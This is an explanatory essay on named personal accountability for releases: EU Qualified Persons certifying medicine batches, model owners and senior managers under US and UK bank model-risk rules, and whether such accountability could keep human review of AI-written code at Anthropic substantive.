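# Named personal accountability for releases: Qualified Persons, model owners and the review of AI-made changes

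## What it means to name one person for a release

Named accountability for releases is a rule that a product, model or software change may go into use only after one identified person has taken responsibility for it. The clearest version is in European medicines law, which requires a Qualified Person (QP) to certify every batch of medicine before the manufacturer may sell it. Finance has looser versions, in which banks assign an owner to each model and UK regulators hold senior managers responsible for parts of a firm. The idea is newly relevant because AI systems now write a great deal of software, and the person who approves their work may not have read it. It is unclear whether the threat of a personal penalty would make that person read it.

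Before a factory in the EU can sell a batch of tablets, a QP reviews the production records and laboratory results. If the QP concludes that the factory made and tested the batch as the law and the product's licence require, the QP certifies it in a register. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the official guidance on this step, requires the firm to keep the batch out of saleable stock until then. The register stays open to inspectors for at least five years, so that anyone who investigates a defect can find out which QP certified the batch.

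Suppose an engineer works on Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's tool with which AI agents write software. An agent has rewritten part of the billing code and opened a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared codebase. Other agents have checked it for bugs, the automatic tests have passed, and a classifier has rated the risk and required one human approval. The engineer looks at the screen and clicks "approve". *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes this process, in which the classifier can require zero, one or two human approvals. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), billing is one of the areas where the team keeps people involved, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

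Both people are signatories, meaning that their names are on the release, whatever their job titles. A release is the decision that lets a batch, model or software change go into use. Certification is a named person's recorded statement that the release meets its requirements. For medicines, certification and release are separate steps. Staff check how the factory made and tested the batch, the Qualified Person (QP) certifies it, and the firm then moves it to saleable stock. Under the guidance, the QP certifies that the batch complies with good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legal quality standard for making medicines, and with its marketing authorisation, the licence that sets how a firm may make, test and sell the product.

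The engineer's approval has no such fixed meaning. It could mean "I read every line" or "I trust the tests". It also comes earlier in the release process. On the Claude Code team, an approved change still has to pass a merge queue, then goes to Anthropic's own staff before gradually reaching the public. The team can also roll the change back, whereas a tablet can't be recalled once a patient has swallowed it.

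### Substantive and nominal review

A substantive review could find a serious defect and stop the release. A nominal review is a recorded approval that the reviewer would have given whatever the content. The difference is what would have happened to a bad batch or change. For a good one, the register shows the same name and date either way. Many reviews fall in between. For example, a reviewer may spot a missing test at a glance but have no chance of noticing a flaw in how the code handles two payments at once.

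An outsider has to judge whether a review was nominal from indirect signs, such as whether reviewers comment. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a product announcement from Anthropic, reports that 16% of the company's pull requests drew substantive comments before it put an AI reviewer on nearly every one, and 54% did afterwards. The AI reviewer found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. A lack of comments does not prove that a review was nominal, since a small clean change may need none, and these are a vendor's figures about its own product. Still, the jump from 16% to 54% is hard to explain if people had been reading closely all along and writing down what they saw.

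From 20 September to 27 October 2026, paddo logged 51 reviews in which another company's model checked a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let one user read another user's files. The numbers are rough, because 12 of the 29 came from a single large pull request and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. Still, they suggest that a signatory who approves a change because an AI reviewer has passed it can let serious defects through. Psychologists call this kind of reliance automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it.

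There is also evidence that software may get better while people read less of it. Wang reports that from June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%, as the team moved most of the reading to machines. If merges had exactly doubled and the revert share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth, and a revert records only a defect that somebody noticed. But the figures are a reason not to treat human review and product quality as the same thing.

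### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People often use these three words as synonyms. Responsibility here means having the job of doing a task, such as checking the batch or reading the change. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be an inspector, a court or a board of directors. A later book chapter, *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, treats the explaining, the debate and the consequences as successive steps, and notes that the consequences can be good as well as bad.

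Personal liability is narrower than accountability. It means that the individual, and not only the firm, can face fines, disqualification, damages or prosecution. A person can be accountable without being liable, because even an awkward meeting or a poor appraisal is a consequence in Bovens's sense.

Suppose the double-refund bug reaches a client of a small software firm, which its founders run as an ordinary partnership without limited liability. Ines, an employee, was assigned to review the change and missed the bug. She has since moved to another project and never hears about the bug again, so she had only responsibility. Tom, who manages the client's account, has to explain the error to the client's auditors, answer their questions and hear their verdict. He had no part in the code and will pay nothing, so he has only accountability. Ruth is a sleeping partner who invested years ago and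 takes no part in the business. The client sues and wins, the firm cannot pay, and Ruth has to pay the debt from her savings. She has only liability, because nobody gave her a task or asked her to explain the error.

Ruth's penalty cannot have improved the review, because she was never in a position to do one. Ines could have done a better review but had little reason to. A rule of named accountability with personal liability is meant to put all three burdens on one person: doing the task, explaining how it was done, and standing to lose something.

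Current practice in software mostly stops at the first. GitHub, which runs the largest site for sharing code, tells developers that they are responsible for any code they commit, even if an AI generated it. The Claude Code team has a similar slogan, "You land it, you own it", where landing a change means merging it. Neither statement identifies a forum or a sanction. A QP, by contrast, keeps a record that the authorities can inspect. The firm remains responsible even when a person is named. The European Commission makes the QP answer for each batch, but the company that holds the marketing authorisation keeps the "ultimate responsibility" for the medicine over its lifetime. Several QPs may divide the work on one batch by written agreement.

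Engineers' seals and aircraft release certificates apply the same idea. In the United States and Canada, a licensed engineer puts a personal seal on the drawings for a bridge or public building, and a licensing board can suspend or withdraw the licence. After maintenance on an airliner, an authorised member of staff signs a certificate of release before the aircraft flies again. In both trades, the signatory's professional standing is partly independent of the employer, so they have something personal to lose and, at least in principle, are in a better position to refuse to sign.

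### More changes than hours to read them

The question is pressing in 2026 because of the volume of AI-written code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported that leading engineers at both companies had stopped writing code by hand.

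The number of separate changes a signatory faces has climbed even faster. In a post on its source control system, Anthropic (2026) gives an average of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. The September figure looks like a peak. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. If each change took ten minutes to review, the work would have required about 52 people reading for eight hours a day in May, and more than 600 on the peak day in September. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it.

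Other firms feel a milder form of the same pressure. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half the respondents said each developer now opens at least 25% more pull requests than before the firm adopted AI tools, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 14% said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

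One option is to have no signatory. When Anthropic announced its AI reviewer in March 2026, it said that approval was "still a human call". By October, its Claude Code team was letting a classifier decide that some changes needed no human approver. *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that in November the company launched Claude Ship, a beta service that lets agents approve changes for customers. The company warned that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. If a change approved this way does harm, whoever turned the service on may be the closest thing to a signatory.

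### Four links between a penalty and a stopped release

An AI-made change is a change to a product, process, model or codebase that an AI system designed or wrote. The claim to test is that personal liability for the signatory would keep human review of such changes substantive. It depends on a chain of four links:

1. The sanction is credible.
2. It raises the signatory's effort.
3. The effort finds defects.
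4. The signatory can stop the release.

A little notation makes the dependence exact. Let S be the size of the sanction and p the chance, as the signatory sees it, that a missed defect will lead to it. Effort e depends on the expected penalty pS. Let q(e) be the chance that this effort finds a defect that is there, and s the chance that a defect, once found, stops the release. The share of defects that review stops is then s × q(e(pS)). If a legislator raises S by a small amount, the share rises in proportion to

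p × e′(pS) × q′(e) × s

where e′ is the extra effort that each unit of expected penalty brings and q′ is the extra detection that each unit of effort brings. The four factors are the four links in order. Because they multiply, a zero anywhere makes the whole product zero, however large the fine. A signatory with 400 changes to approve before lunch has no more effort to give to each of them, so e′ is close to zero and a tenfold penalty changes nothing. The formula leaves out some things a frightened signatory might do, such as refusing sound releases or spending the extra hours on a defensive paper trail.

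To judge whether the threat of sanctions is credible, readers can use legal texts to see which sanctions exist, and case records to see whether anyone has imposed them, on whom and for what. The offence matters because if authorities punish only fraud, a tired but honest reviewer has little to fear. Records of people who signed documents in bulk also help, because they show how real signatories judged the risk.

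Economic theory can help predict when fear of a penalty should make people take more care and when it should not. Laboratory experiments can make randomly chosen participants answerable and compare how hard they check with how hard the others do. Studies of firms before and after a signature became compulsory are closer to real working conditions, but legislators tend to change several rules at once, which makes the effect of the signature hard to isolate.

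Testing the third link requires cases where a defect is known to be present. Experimenters can plant errors and count how many reviewers catch, but researchers in the field have to wait for failures and work backwards. Anthropic worked backwards from past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. Its engineers, whom the company ranks among the best in the world at this work, had missed those bugs. Reviewers may also be limited by how well they understand the code, since extra hours help less if they cannot follow it. In the survey that Kerner describes, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

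Evidence about a signatory's power to stop a release comes from the rules, counts of refusals, and cases in which managers overrode or bypassed the signatory. *Will the EU Concept of a Qualified Person spread the World?*, a trade article, describes the QP's central responsibility as withholding certification until every necessary task is complete. Quarantine enforces that refusal by keeping uncertified batches off the market. An engineer can also block a merge by withholding a required approval, but may be less independent than a QP. The Claude Code team says it aims for most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, and Wang notes that this person can be the author. In that case, the author could stop the release only by rejecting their own work.

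## The Qualified Person in European medicines law

The Second Council Directive on medicines (75/319/EEC) created the QP in 1975 by requiring every manufacturer to have at least one permanently at its disposal. In 2001 the EU consolidated its medicines laws into Directive 2001/83/EC, which kept the QP rules as Articles 48 to 52. The UK kept the role when it left the EU. Its *QP Code of Practice* (2025), maintained by three professional societies for pharmacists, biologists and chemists, describes the QP as unique to the UK and the EU, though a few other countries, such as Switzerland, have since adopted something similar.

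Article 51 requires the QP to certify every batch. A laboratory in a member state must first fully analyse any batch from outside the EU, unless the EU has an agreement with the exporting country. Other member states accept the QP's signed control report on an imported batch instead of repeating the tests, so a QP who signs carelessly can let a bad batch into the whole EU.

A directive binds governments, which must write its rules into their own law. Article 52 lets them choose whether to enforce QPs' duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. As a result, QPs across the EU have nearly the same duties but can face quite different penalties for neglecting them.

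### The directive of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the EU published Directive (EU) 2026/2649, which replaces the 2001 rules. It enters into force on 23 December, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines. The law firm D Young & Co says member states have 24 months from entry into force to write the directive into national law. Until then, QPs keep working under the 2001 rules.

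The Council of the European Union (2026) circulated the compromise text in February. Articles 151 to 154 of that text cover the QP. According to a commentary on Mondaq, only minor technical or editorial changes were expected after that, but these may have shifted the article numbers.

| Subject | 2001 directive | New directive (compromise text) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a QP | Article 48 | Article 151 | The QP must live and work in the EU |
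| Qualifications | Articles 49 and 50 | Article 152 and Annex III | The firm and the QP must both ensure that the QP's experience suits the products |
| Duties | Article 51 | Article 153 | The QP also supervises decentralised sites |
| Discipline | Article 52 | Article 154 | A suspension applies to all the manufacturing authorisations concerned |

A manufacturing authorisation is a firm's permit to make medicines and is separate from the marketing authorisation for each product. The new rule on suspension matters most to QPs who work under contract for several firms. If an authority suspends a QP for neglect at one firm, the QP presumably has to stop certifying at the others too, and could lose all their income rather than one client.

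Decentralised sites are small units that make or finish a medicine close to the patient, for example in a hospital. Under the new text, the QP at the central site has to audit these sites, visit them periodically and make sure they follow GMP. The QP also has to report any changes to the authorities once a year, and immediately report any that could affect quality or safety. One QP could end up supervising dozens of sites. The directive requires the central site's resources to match the number of sites and how active they are, but it sets no ratio.

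Otherwise the Qualified Person's job stays much the same. The trade article *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* found that moving the qualification rules to an annex would "not bring a real relief". It also noted that the reform allows regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can try new methods, such as AI-driven quality control release, under close supervision. Separately, a draft Annex 22 to the EU's GMP guide would set rules for AI in medicine factories.

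### What the QP has to do in person

The European Commission revised Annex 16 in 2015 because supply chains had become global and member states interpreted the old version differently. A Qualified Person may certify only for a manufacturer or importer described in the marketing authorisation, and must know in detail the steps they take responsibility for.

Paragraph 1.6 lists three things that the QP must "personally ensure" before certifying a batch:

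- The manufacturing authorisation permits the certification.
- The firm has met any additional duties in national law.
- The register records the certification.

All three are formalities. A QP could see to them without opening a single test result.

The main requirements are in paragraph 1.7, which lists 21 further matters. They include the source of the raw materials, audits of every factory involved, the training of staff, the completeness of the records, the laboratory results, open complaints and the anti-counterfeiting features on the pack. Point 1.7.15 requires that someone has evaluated the effect of any change to manufacturing or testing, and that any extra checks are complete. The QP is responsible for ensuring all 21, but may delegate the tasks to trained staff or outside firms. The Commission accepts that the QP "will need to rely" on the firm's quality system, and requires continuing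 assurance that this reliance is "well founded".

The QP doesn't check everything personally, and the rules don't require it. The QP can delegate tasks but remains answerable for the results. A chemist runs the assay and an auditor visits the supplier, but if either does the work badly, an inspector can still ask the QP why he or she relied on it.

There is a good case for this arrangement. A modern medicine may pass through factories in several countries, and no single person could repeat all the checks. The chemist probably reads an assay better than the QP does. If the law required the QP to check everything personally, the QP would probably glance at each item and sign.

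Knowing when reliance is well founded is difficult. The audit section of Annex 16 gives some guidance. When an outside firm audits a supplier, the QP should make sure that someone has assessed and approved the report in writing. The QP should also know about any audit result with a critical impact on quality before certifying the batches it affects. The *QP Code of Practice* adds that a QP should spend enough time at the factory to oversee it effectively. Neither document specifies how many hours are enough, or how many of the delegated checks the QP should repeat.

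An engineer who approves a change because an AI reviewer passed it is also relying on a system. By the QP's standard, this would be acceptable only if the engineer could show good reason to trust the reviewer, for instance by planting known bugs in some changes and counting how many it caught. Without such evidence, the engineer is like a QP who relies on a laboratory without ever having looked at an audit of it.

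### A batch made after a process change

Suppose Marta is the QP at an Irish factory that makes blood-pressure tablets and sends them to Denmark for packaging. The factory installs a new dryer for the powder it presses into tablets. The drying settings in the marketing authorisation stay the same. Engineers compare the new dryer with the old one, run three trial batches and conclude that the tablets are no different. A few weeks later, during batch 207, the dryer runs six degrees above the permitted limit for 12 minutes.

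Marta does not see the dryer overheat but reads about it in a file. The file contains the production record, the temperature log, laboratory results showing that the tablets meet their specification, the engineers' assessment of the new dryer, and a deviation report in which an investigator blames the overheating on a sticking valve. Jonas, the QP at the packaging plant in Denmark, sends a signed statement that his site did its part properly.

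Section 3 of Annex 16 covers unexpected deviations like this one. It lets a QP consider certifying the batch if the ingredients, packaging materials and finished product all meet their registered specifications. The firm should investigate the deviation thoroughly and correct its root cause. It also has to assess the possible effect on quality, safety and efficacy, and conclude that the effect is negligible. Staff should consider adding the batch to the stability programme, in which they test stored samples over time. For biological medicines, such as vaccines, they must also allow for the chance that departing from the approved process affects safety in unexpected ways.

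This gives Marta a little leeway. She couldn't use section 3 if the tablets had failed the test for active ingredient. She also couldn't use it if the factory had decided to keep the higher temperature because it saved time. The deviation would then be a planned change, and the firm would have to apply to vary the marketing authorisation.

Marta's judgement is most useful when she compares documents. The engineers' assessment and the deviation report each look complete. Reading them together, she notices that the sticking valve is part of the new dryer, and that the engineers ran their trial batches at half the normal size. The valve may stick whenever the load is full, so she refuses to certify the batch until someone has tested that. Annex 16 requires both evaluations, but it can't ensure that a QP considers them together. Another QP might have checked only that both reports were present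 and signed, and then approved the batch.

She also depends on what other people wrote down. If the temperature probe had failed, the file would contain no deviation report, and even a careful reading would not have revealed the overheating.

Suppose the engineers run full-size tests, replace the valve and show that the effect on batch 207 was negligible. Marta certifies the batch and records in the register that it satisfies Article 51. The batch certificate, for which Annex 16 supplies a template, gives the product, the batch number, the countries of destination, her name, her signature and the date. It also states, above her name, that all manufacturing stages were in "full compliance" with GMP and the marketing authorisation. This fits awkwardly with a batch that went over its temperature limit, but section 3 in effect treats a negligible deviation as compatible with certification. The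 template has no space for her reasons or the time she spent, so an inspector would need the deviation file to find out whether she thought about the valve.

Marta then sends the packaging plant in Denmark a formal notice, and staff there can move the tablets out of quarantine.

Marta shares responsibility with Jonas, who answers for the packaging he confirmed, though she could have taken responsibility for every stage herself. Their written agreement has to set out, among other things, who assesses the effect of each deviation. Without one, each might assume the other had looked into a labelling fault. Even with the agreement, Marta can't ignore the packaging, because the QP who certifies the finished batch should know about any deviation that could affect its compliance. If Jonas reports a labelling fault and she certifies the batch anyway, both may have to explain themselves.

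Point 1.7.15 applies to "any change", whoever designed it, so the same assessment would have gone to Marta if an AI system had proposed the new dryer and its settings.

### What gives the signature force

Article 49 of the 2001 directive requires a QP to have completed a university course, normally of at least four years, in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. It also requires two years of practical experience in testing medicines at an authorised manufacturer, or less after a longer degree. These requirements give QPs the knowledge to find some defects, and also a career that they could lose.

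In the UK, the manufacturing authorisation lists the firm's QPs by name. In the EU, a firm that replaces a QP unexpectedly has to tell the authority at once, and the new directive keeps this duty. The firm can still dismiss a QP who keeps refusing batches, but the authority will hear of the change.

A batch stays in quarantine if the QP refuses to certify it. The *QP Code of Practice* makes refusal a professional duty when the QP lacks the experience or knowledge to judge a type of product. Under the code, QPs have duties to patients and the licensing authorities as well as to their employer. A QP whose employer is pressing for a signature can ask their professional society for confidential advice, and the society will put the QP in touch with an experienced colleague.

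A member state may suspend a QP as soon as disciplinary or administrative proceedings for neglecting the job begin. In the UK, certifying a batch without adequate oversight of the quality system may count as professional misconduct. Certifying a batch without making sure that the necessary tests took place also counts as misconduct, whether done "intentionally or unintentionally". The professional societies can strike a member off their registers, and the licensing authority can delete the QP's name from a firm's authorisation.

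Because it includes the word "unintentionally", the British rule as written covers an honest QP who signs certificates carelessly as well as a fraudulent one. Whether authorities punish honest carelessness in practice has to be judged from the disciplinary cases.

Some member states can also prosecute. Germany's Medicines Act makes it a crime to put a medicine on the market when there is well-founded suspicion that it does more harm than medical science considers acceptable. The maximum penalty in an ordinary case is three years in prison, or one year if the offender was negligent. The offence applies to anyone, so a prosecutor would have to show that the QP's own conduct helped put the medicine on sale. Carelessly certifying a batch that turned out to be harmless would not be enough for a conviction.

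### The employer's money and the insurer's

The firm that wants to sell a batch also pays the QP who can block its release. In a small company, the manufacturer can also be the QP, since both the old directive and the new one allow this if he or she has the right qualifications. Contract QPs are formally independent, but a client who finds one too strict can hire another.

The new directive makes the QP responsible "without prejudice to their relationship with" the firm, so a manager's instruction to sign should be no excuse. Firms must give QPs the resources they need. Under the British code, QPs should tell senior management if there are too few of them for the work, and the lead QP should ideally be on the senior management team. But a QP concerned about workload is still expected to go first to the people who set the budget.

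The same code advises every QP to have adequate professional indemnity insurance, which typically pays for legal defence and damages. Insurance makes a large claim much less frightening, and so weakens any incentive that the claim would have created. It also benefits injured patients, since few QPs could pay much from their savings. However, the new directive treats the manufacturer as the producer who is liable for damages, so a patient would be more likely to sue the firm than the QP.

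Insurance can't reverse a QP's removal from a professional register or spare them a prison sentence, so the serious personal threat for most QPs is losing their career.

### What QPs say they would sign

When an inspection finds that a factory breaks GMP, the authorities may enter a statement of non-compliance in the EU's database. If QPs then stop certifying medicines from that factory, patients may run out. The *European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues* covers this difficult case. The association, a professional group, sent its questions to nearly 1,800 members, and 413 replied.

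To avoid a shortage, 44% would be prepared to certify a batch despite the statement. The figure rose to 60% if the medicine was critical, meaning that patients with a serious disease depend on it and have no suitable alternative. More than 90% thought they would need to contact the authorities before certifying.

I don't think the figures prove that QPs will sign for a factory that has failed inspection, because a patient who misses a heart medicine may be in more danger than one who takes a tablet from a factory with poor records. A critic could take the figures that way, however.

 

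Nearly all the QPs wanted to call the authorities first, which also suggests that few of them would take the decision alone. But consulting the regulator weakens named accountability. Once the regulator has agreed, the QP's name is on the certificate but the judgement is partly the regulator's, and it would be hard to discipline the QP for it afterwards. The certificate's standard wording would also be a problem, since it declares full compliance with GMP.

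The percentages are also uncertain. Only 23% of the members replied, and those with strong views may have been the most likely to do so. The 44% who said they would certify amount to about 182 people. If all the members who didn't reply would have refused, the true share would be about 10%, and if they would all have certified, it would be about 87%. The real figure is probably far from both extremes, but the survey doesn't provide enough information to narrow the range. The survey also asked about a hypothetical case, so respondents faced no risk to their licences and no pressure from a sales director.

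In an earlier survey, conducted in March 2020 as the pandemic spread, the association asked members about certifying batches away from the factory, and more than 300 replied. *Survey of qualified persons on remote certification* (Kissel and Cockburn, 2021) reports that about 30% had already certified remotely. Almost half said that it would not be an option in their country, although the association believes that EU law allows it. QPs in the same country often disagreed about the rules. Many German QPs understood that remote certification was forbidden, but none could point to a public document that banned it.

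The survey also covered what a QP needs to see. The UK medicines regulator had listed at least 15 types of data that a QP working remotely should be able to consult. More than 90% of respondents considered four of them essential: batch records, quality control results, relevant deviations and reports of results outside specification. For nine of the others, up to half the respondents did not think access was essential.

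There are innocent explanations. A QP who has worked at a factory for ten years may know its suppliers and audits well enough not to look them up for each batch, and Annex 16 lets staff handle many of these matters. Respondents who had never certified remotely were partly guessing. But Kissel and Cockburn, who write from the association's side, still concluded that some QPs appeared to be taking too much compliance risk.

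Some answers suggest confusion about the signature itself. Although a QP certifies a batch by signing the register, only 35% of those who certified remotely thought they needed to clarify where the register was. Kissel and Cockburn suspect that some QPs confuse certification with issuing the batch certificate or moving the goods to saleable stock. On a differently worded question about how to complete the register, 75% agreed that clarification was needed, so the wording may account for part of the result.

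Fewer than 80% of respondents considered it necessary to have access to the relevant parts of the marketing authorisation and related changes, which is the most relevant answer for a process change. The rest may rely on colleagues to compare the batch with the current version, as Annex 16 permits. If those colleagues miss an unapproved change and the laboratory results look normal, a QP who works from the four popular documents could certify the batch without seeing any sign of a problem.

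## Model owners and senior managers in bank regulation

In banking, a release is often a model, a statistical method that turns data into an estimate the bank acts on. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, price securities and calculate how much capital they need to absorb losses. Neither US nor UK regulators require one person to certify each model, as a QP certifies each batch of medicine. US regulators let banks divide responsibility for a model among their staff. UK regulators also want banks to name a senior manager, whom they can fine if the bank breaks the rules and the manager did too little to prevent it.

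A credit model, for example, estimates the probability that a borrower will default. The bank then calculates:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the money lost × amount lent

On a $10,000 loan where the bank would lose 60% of its money in a default, an estimated default probability of 2% gives an expected loss of $120. If the true probability is 4%, the expected loss is $240. A bank that charges $180 to cover defaults would expect to gain $60 per loan but would actually lose $60 on average. Over 50,000 loans, the difference is $6 million. Nobody could spot the error from a single loan, since most borrowers repay at either default rate, and it may emerge only as defaults accumulate a year or two later.

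### One credit model and four jobs

For 15 years, the standard US account of who answers for a bank's model was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance gives the model owner "ultimate accountability" for the model's use and performance, within the bank's own policies. Developers build and test the model, and validators, who should have no stake in the result, check whether it is sound. Internal auditors check whether the owners, developers and validators did their jobs.

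Suppose Hannah runs personal lending at a US bank and owns its credit model, which relies on the income applicants declare. Daniel, a developer, asks an AI agent to rewrite the model to estimate income from applicants' bank statements instead. He tests both versions on 40,000 past loans, of which 1,040 ended in default. The old version predicts 800 defaults and the new one predicts 1,000. Hannah is pleased and asks for approval to use the new version.

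Sofia, a validator in the risk department, changes one input at a time to check whether the estimates respond sensibly. When she adds transfers between a customer's own accounts, the predicted risk falls, because the new code counts money moved out of savings as income. In the test data, 2,400 borrowers often made such transfers. The model predicted 43 defaults among them, but 122 defaulted. The problem did not show in the overall figures because the model slightly overestimated everyone else's risk.

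Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should validate a material change before putting it into use. If the validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight constraints, until the deficiencies are resolved. In this case, the model committee approves the new version only for customers who rarely move money between accounts, and keeps the old version for the rest. Hannah records the limit in the bank's model inventory. Daniel corrects the code, and Sofia tests it again before the committee lifts the limit.

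Some months later Carmen, an internal auditor, picks this change from the log. Without redoing the statistics, she checks whether Sofia did her review on time and had the skill and independence to do it, and whether the lending staff kept to the limit.

It's hard to say which of them is the signatory. Hannah's name is in the inventory, Sofia's is on the validation report, and the committee's decision is in its minutes. This division makes sense, since Hannah probably couldn't have found the error herself. But if Sofia had looked only at the overall figures, Hannah and the committee could each have said that they relied on validation. A QP who relies on colleagues still has to certify the whole batch.

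### What makes a challenge effective

Sofia's work is effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve and OCC defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. They wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator needs a reason to look hard, the skill to find the error and the standing to get it fixed. These roughly match effort, detection and the power to stop, the last three links between a penalty and a stopped release.

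To create the incentive, the agencies suggested that banks separate validators from developers and tie validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their reviews, rather than proposing fines. Unlike a penalty, which usually follows a failure, this lets a bank reward a careful review that finds nothing. The difficulty is judging which reviews were careful.

The 2011 guidance cautions against relying on challenge from the people who use a model, because they concentrate on whatever affects their own results and are less likely to question an estimate that works in their favour. Hannah's division earns more when it lends more, so she had little reason to ask why the new model gave some borrowers such low risk estimates. A personal penalty might counteract that bias, but it would have to outweigh the incentive from her bonus.

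The agencies also suggested judging validators' influence by whether the bank can point to actual cases in which validation led it to change a model or how it used one. This test is a better sign of substantive review than a signature, but it isn't conclusive, because a bank with excellent developers may need few changes and a validator can always demand trivial ones. Still, an examiner would have good reason to be suspicious if validators had approved 500 models without prompting any changes.

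### The US position since April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance, which bankers know as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's same-day bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the handbook that OCC examiners had used on the subject.

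The section on roles no longer mentions a model owner. Instead, the agencies call it sound practice to "delineate the individual(s) responsible" for the main activities, from model development through validation to monitoring. Banks can still call someone like Hannah the owner, and many probably will, since their policies and software already use the term. The agencies also keep effective challenge, which they describe as the work of people with the expertise, independence and standing to change a model.

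The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year and for validation of material changes. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies now let the timing vary with the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model earlier if it adds controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

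The agencies also state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. They could therefore act against a bank that never validated its largest credit model if this amounted to an unsafe or unsound practice, but not merely because the bank didn't follow SR 26-2.

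A US model owner therefore holds an assigned role, and the guidance creates no personal legal liability. The same was true under SR 11-7, where "ultimate accountability" described a job inside the bank, and an owner who neglected it would answer to their employer. The new text's reference to "individual(s)" doesn't change that.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets regulators fine bank employees like Hannah and ban them from the industry. But a ban requires, among other things, personal dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. Hannah might lose her career if she hid Sofia's findings, but if she honestly failed to notice that the model was treating savings as income, her manager would be more likely to punish her than regulators would.

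SR 26-2 also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. They tell banks to use their own risk management and governance to decide what controls these tools need. Other AI, such as a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applications, remains in scope.

The exclusion probably doesn't cover Daniel's change. The agent that wrote the code is out of scope, but the result is still a statistical credit model, and the guidance contains no exemption for models that an AI system has altered. Sofia's review would matter just as much. However, the guidance doesn't cover how far a bank should trust the agent itself, or how many of its changes one validator could sensibly check in a day. In April, the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

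### A named senior manager in the UK

In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published *SS1/23*, a supervisory statement on model risk. The statement took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. It covers every model that informs these firms' business decisions, whatever the technology.

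The PRA defines the model owner as "the individual accountable" for a model's development, implementation and use. The owner's duties, set out in the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks*, include making sure that the model has had the right validation and that its inventory entry is accurate. Banks should also have procedures for approving material changes, including independent review, and should define what counts as material. The approver can be a person or a committee.

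The UK definition of a model is wider than the American one because it allows qualitative output. It could cover a system that reads a loan file and writes a summary for the lending officer. In the US, SR 26-2 covers only methods that produce quantitative estimates, and it also excludes generative AI.

The main difference is a level higher, where the bank has to give at least one senior manager overall responsibility for its model risk framework, meaning the policies, staff and controls that apply to all its models. This should be the most senior person responsible for the risks from those models. According to the PRA's summary of consultation responses, reproduced by the information service Better Regulation, firms agreed that the chief risk officer was the most likely choice. Some also complained that the proposed duties were too prescriptive, and the final text says the job "may include"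 duties such as ensuring effective challenge, acting promptly on problems and providing enough resources.

In its *Overview of the principles*, the PRA reasons that greater accountability should make senior managers and boards more engaged, which will make model risk management work better. This applies the argument for personal liability to people one step removed from the review itself. The PRA presents this reasoning as a judgement rather than a finding, and researchers have since tried to measure the regime's effects.

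Owners, developers and users remain responsible for individual models, so the senior manager doesn't take over Hannah's job. At a bank with 1,000 models, the chief risk officer may never have heard of the one that scores personal loans.

### The duty of responsibility

SS1/23 fits into the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which Parliament created after the financial crisis and which began in 2016. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which describes the parts of the business he or she is responsible for managing. The firm sends the statement to the regulator when it applies for the manager's approval, and updates it when the job changes significantly. Larger firms also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so that gaps and overlaps are easier to see. The PRA expects model risk to appear in the statement of the senior manager responsible for it.

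Unlike a batch certificate, a statement of responsibilities describes a job and does not certify that any particular model is fit for use. It becomes useful after a failure, when it makes it harder for executives to claim that the problem was a colleague's responsibility.

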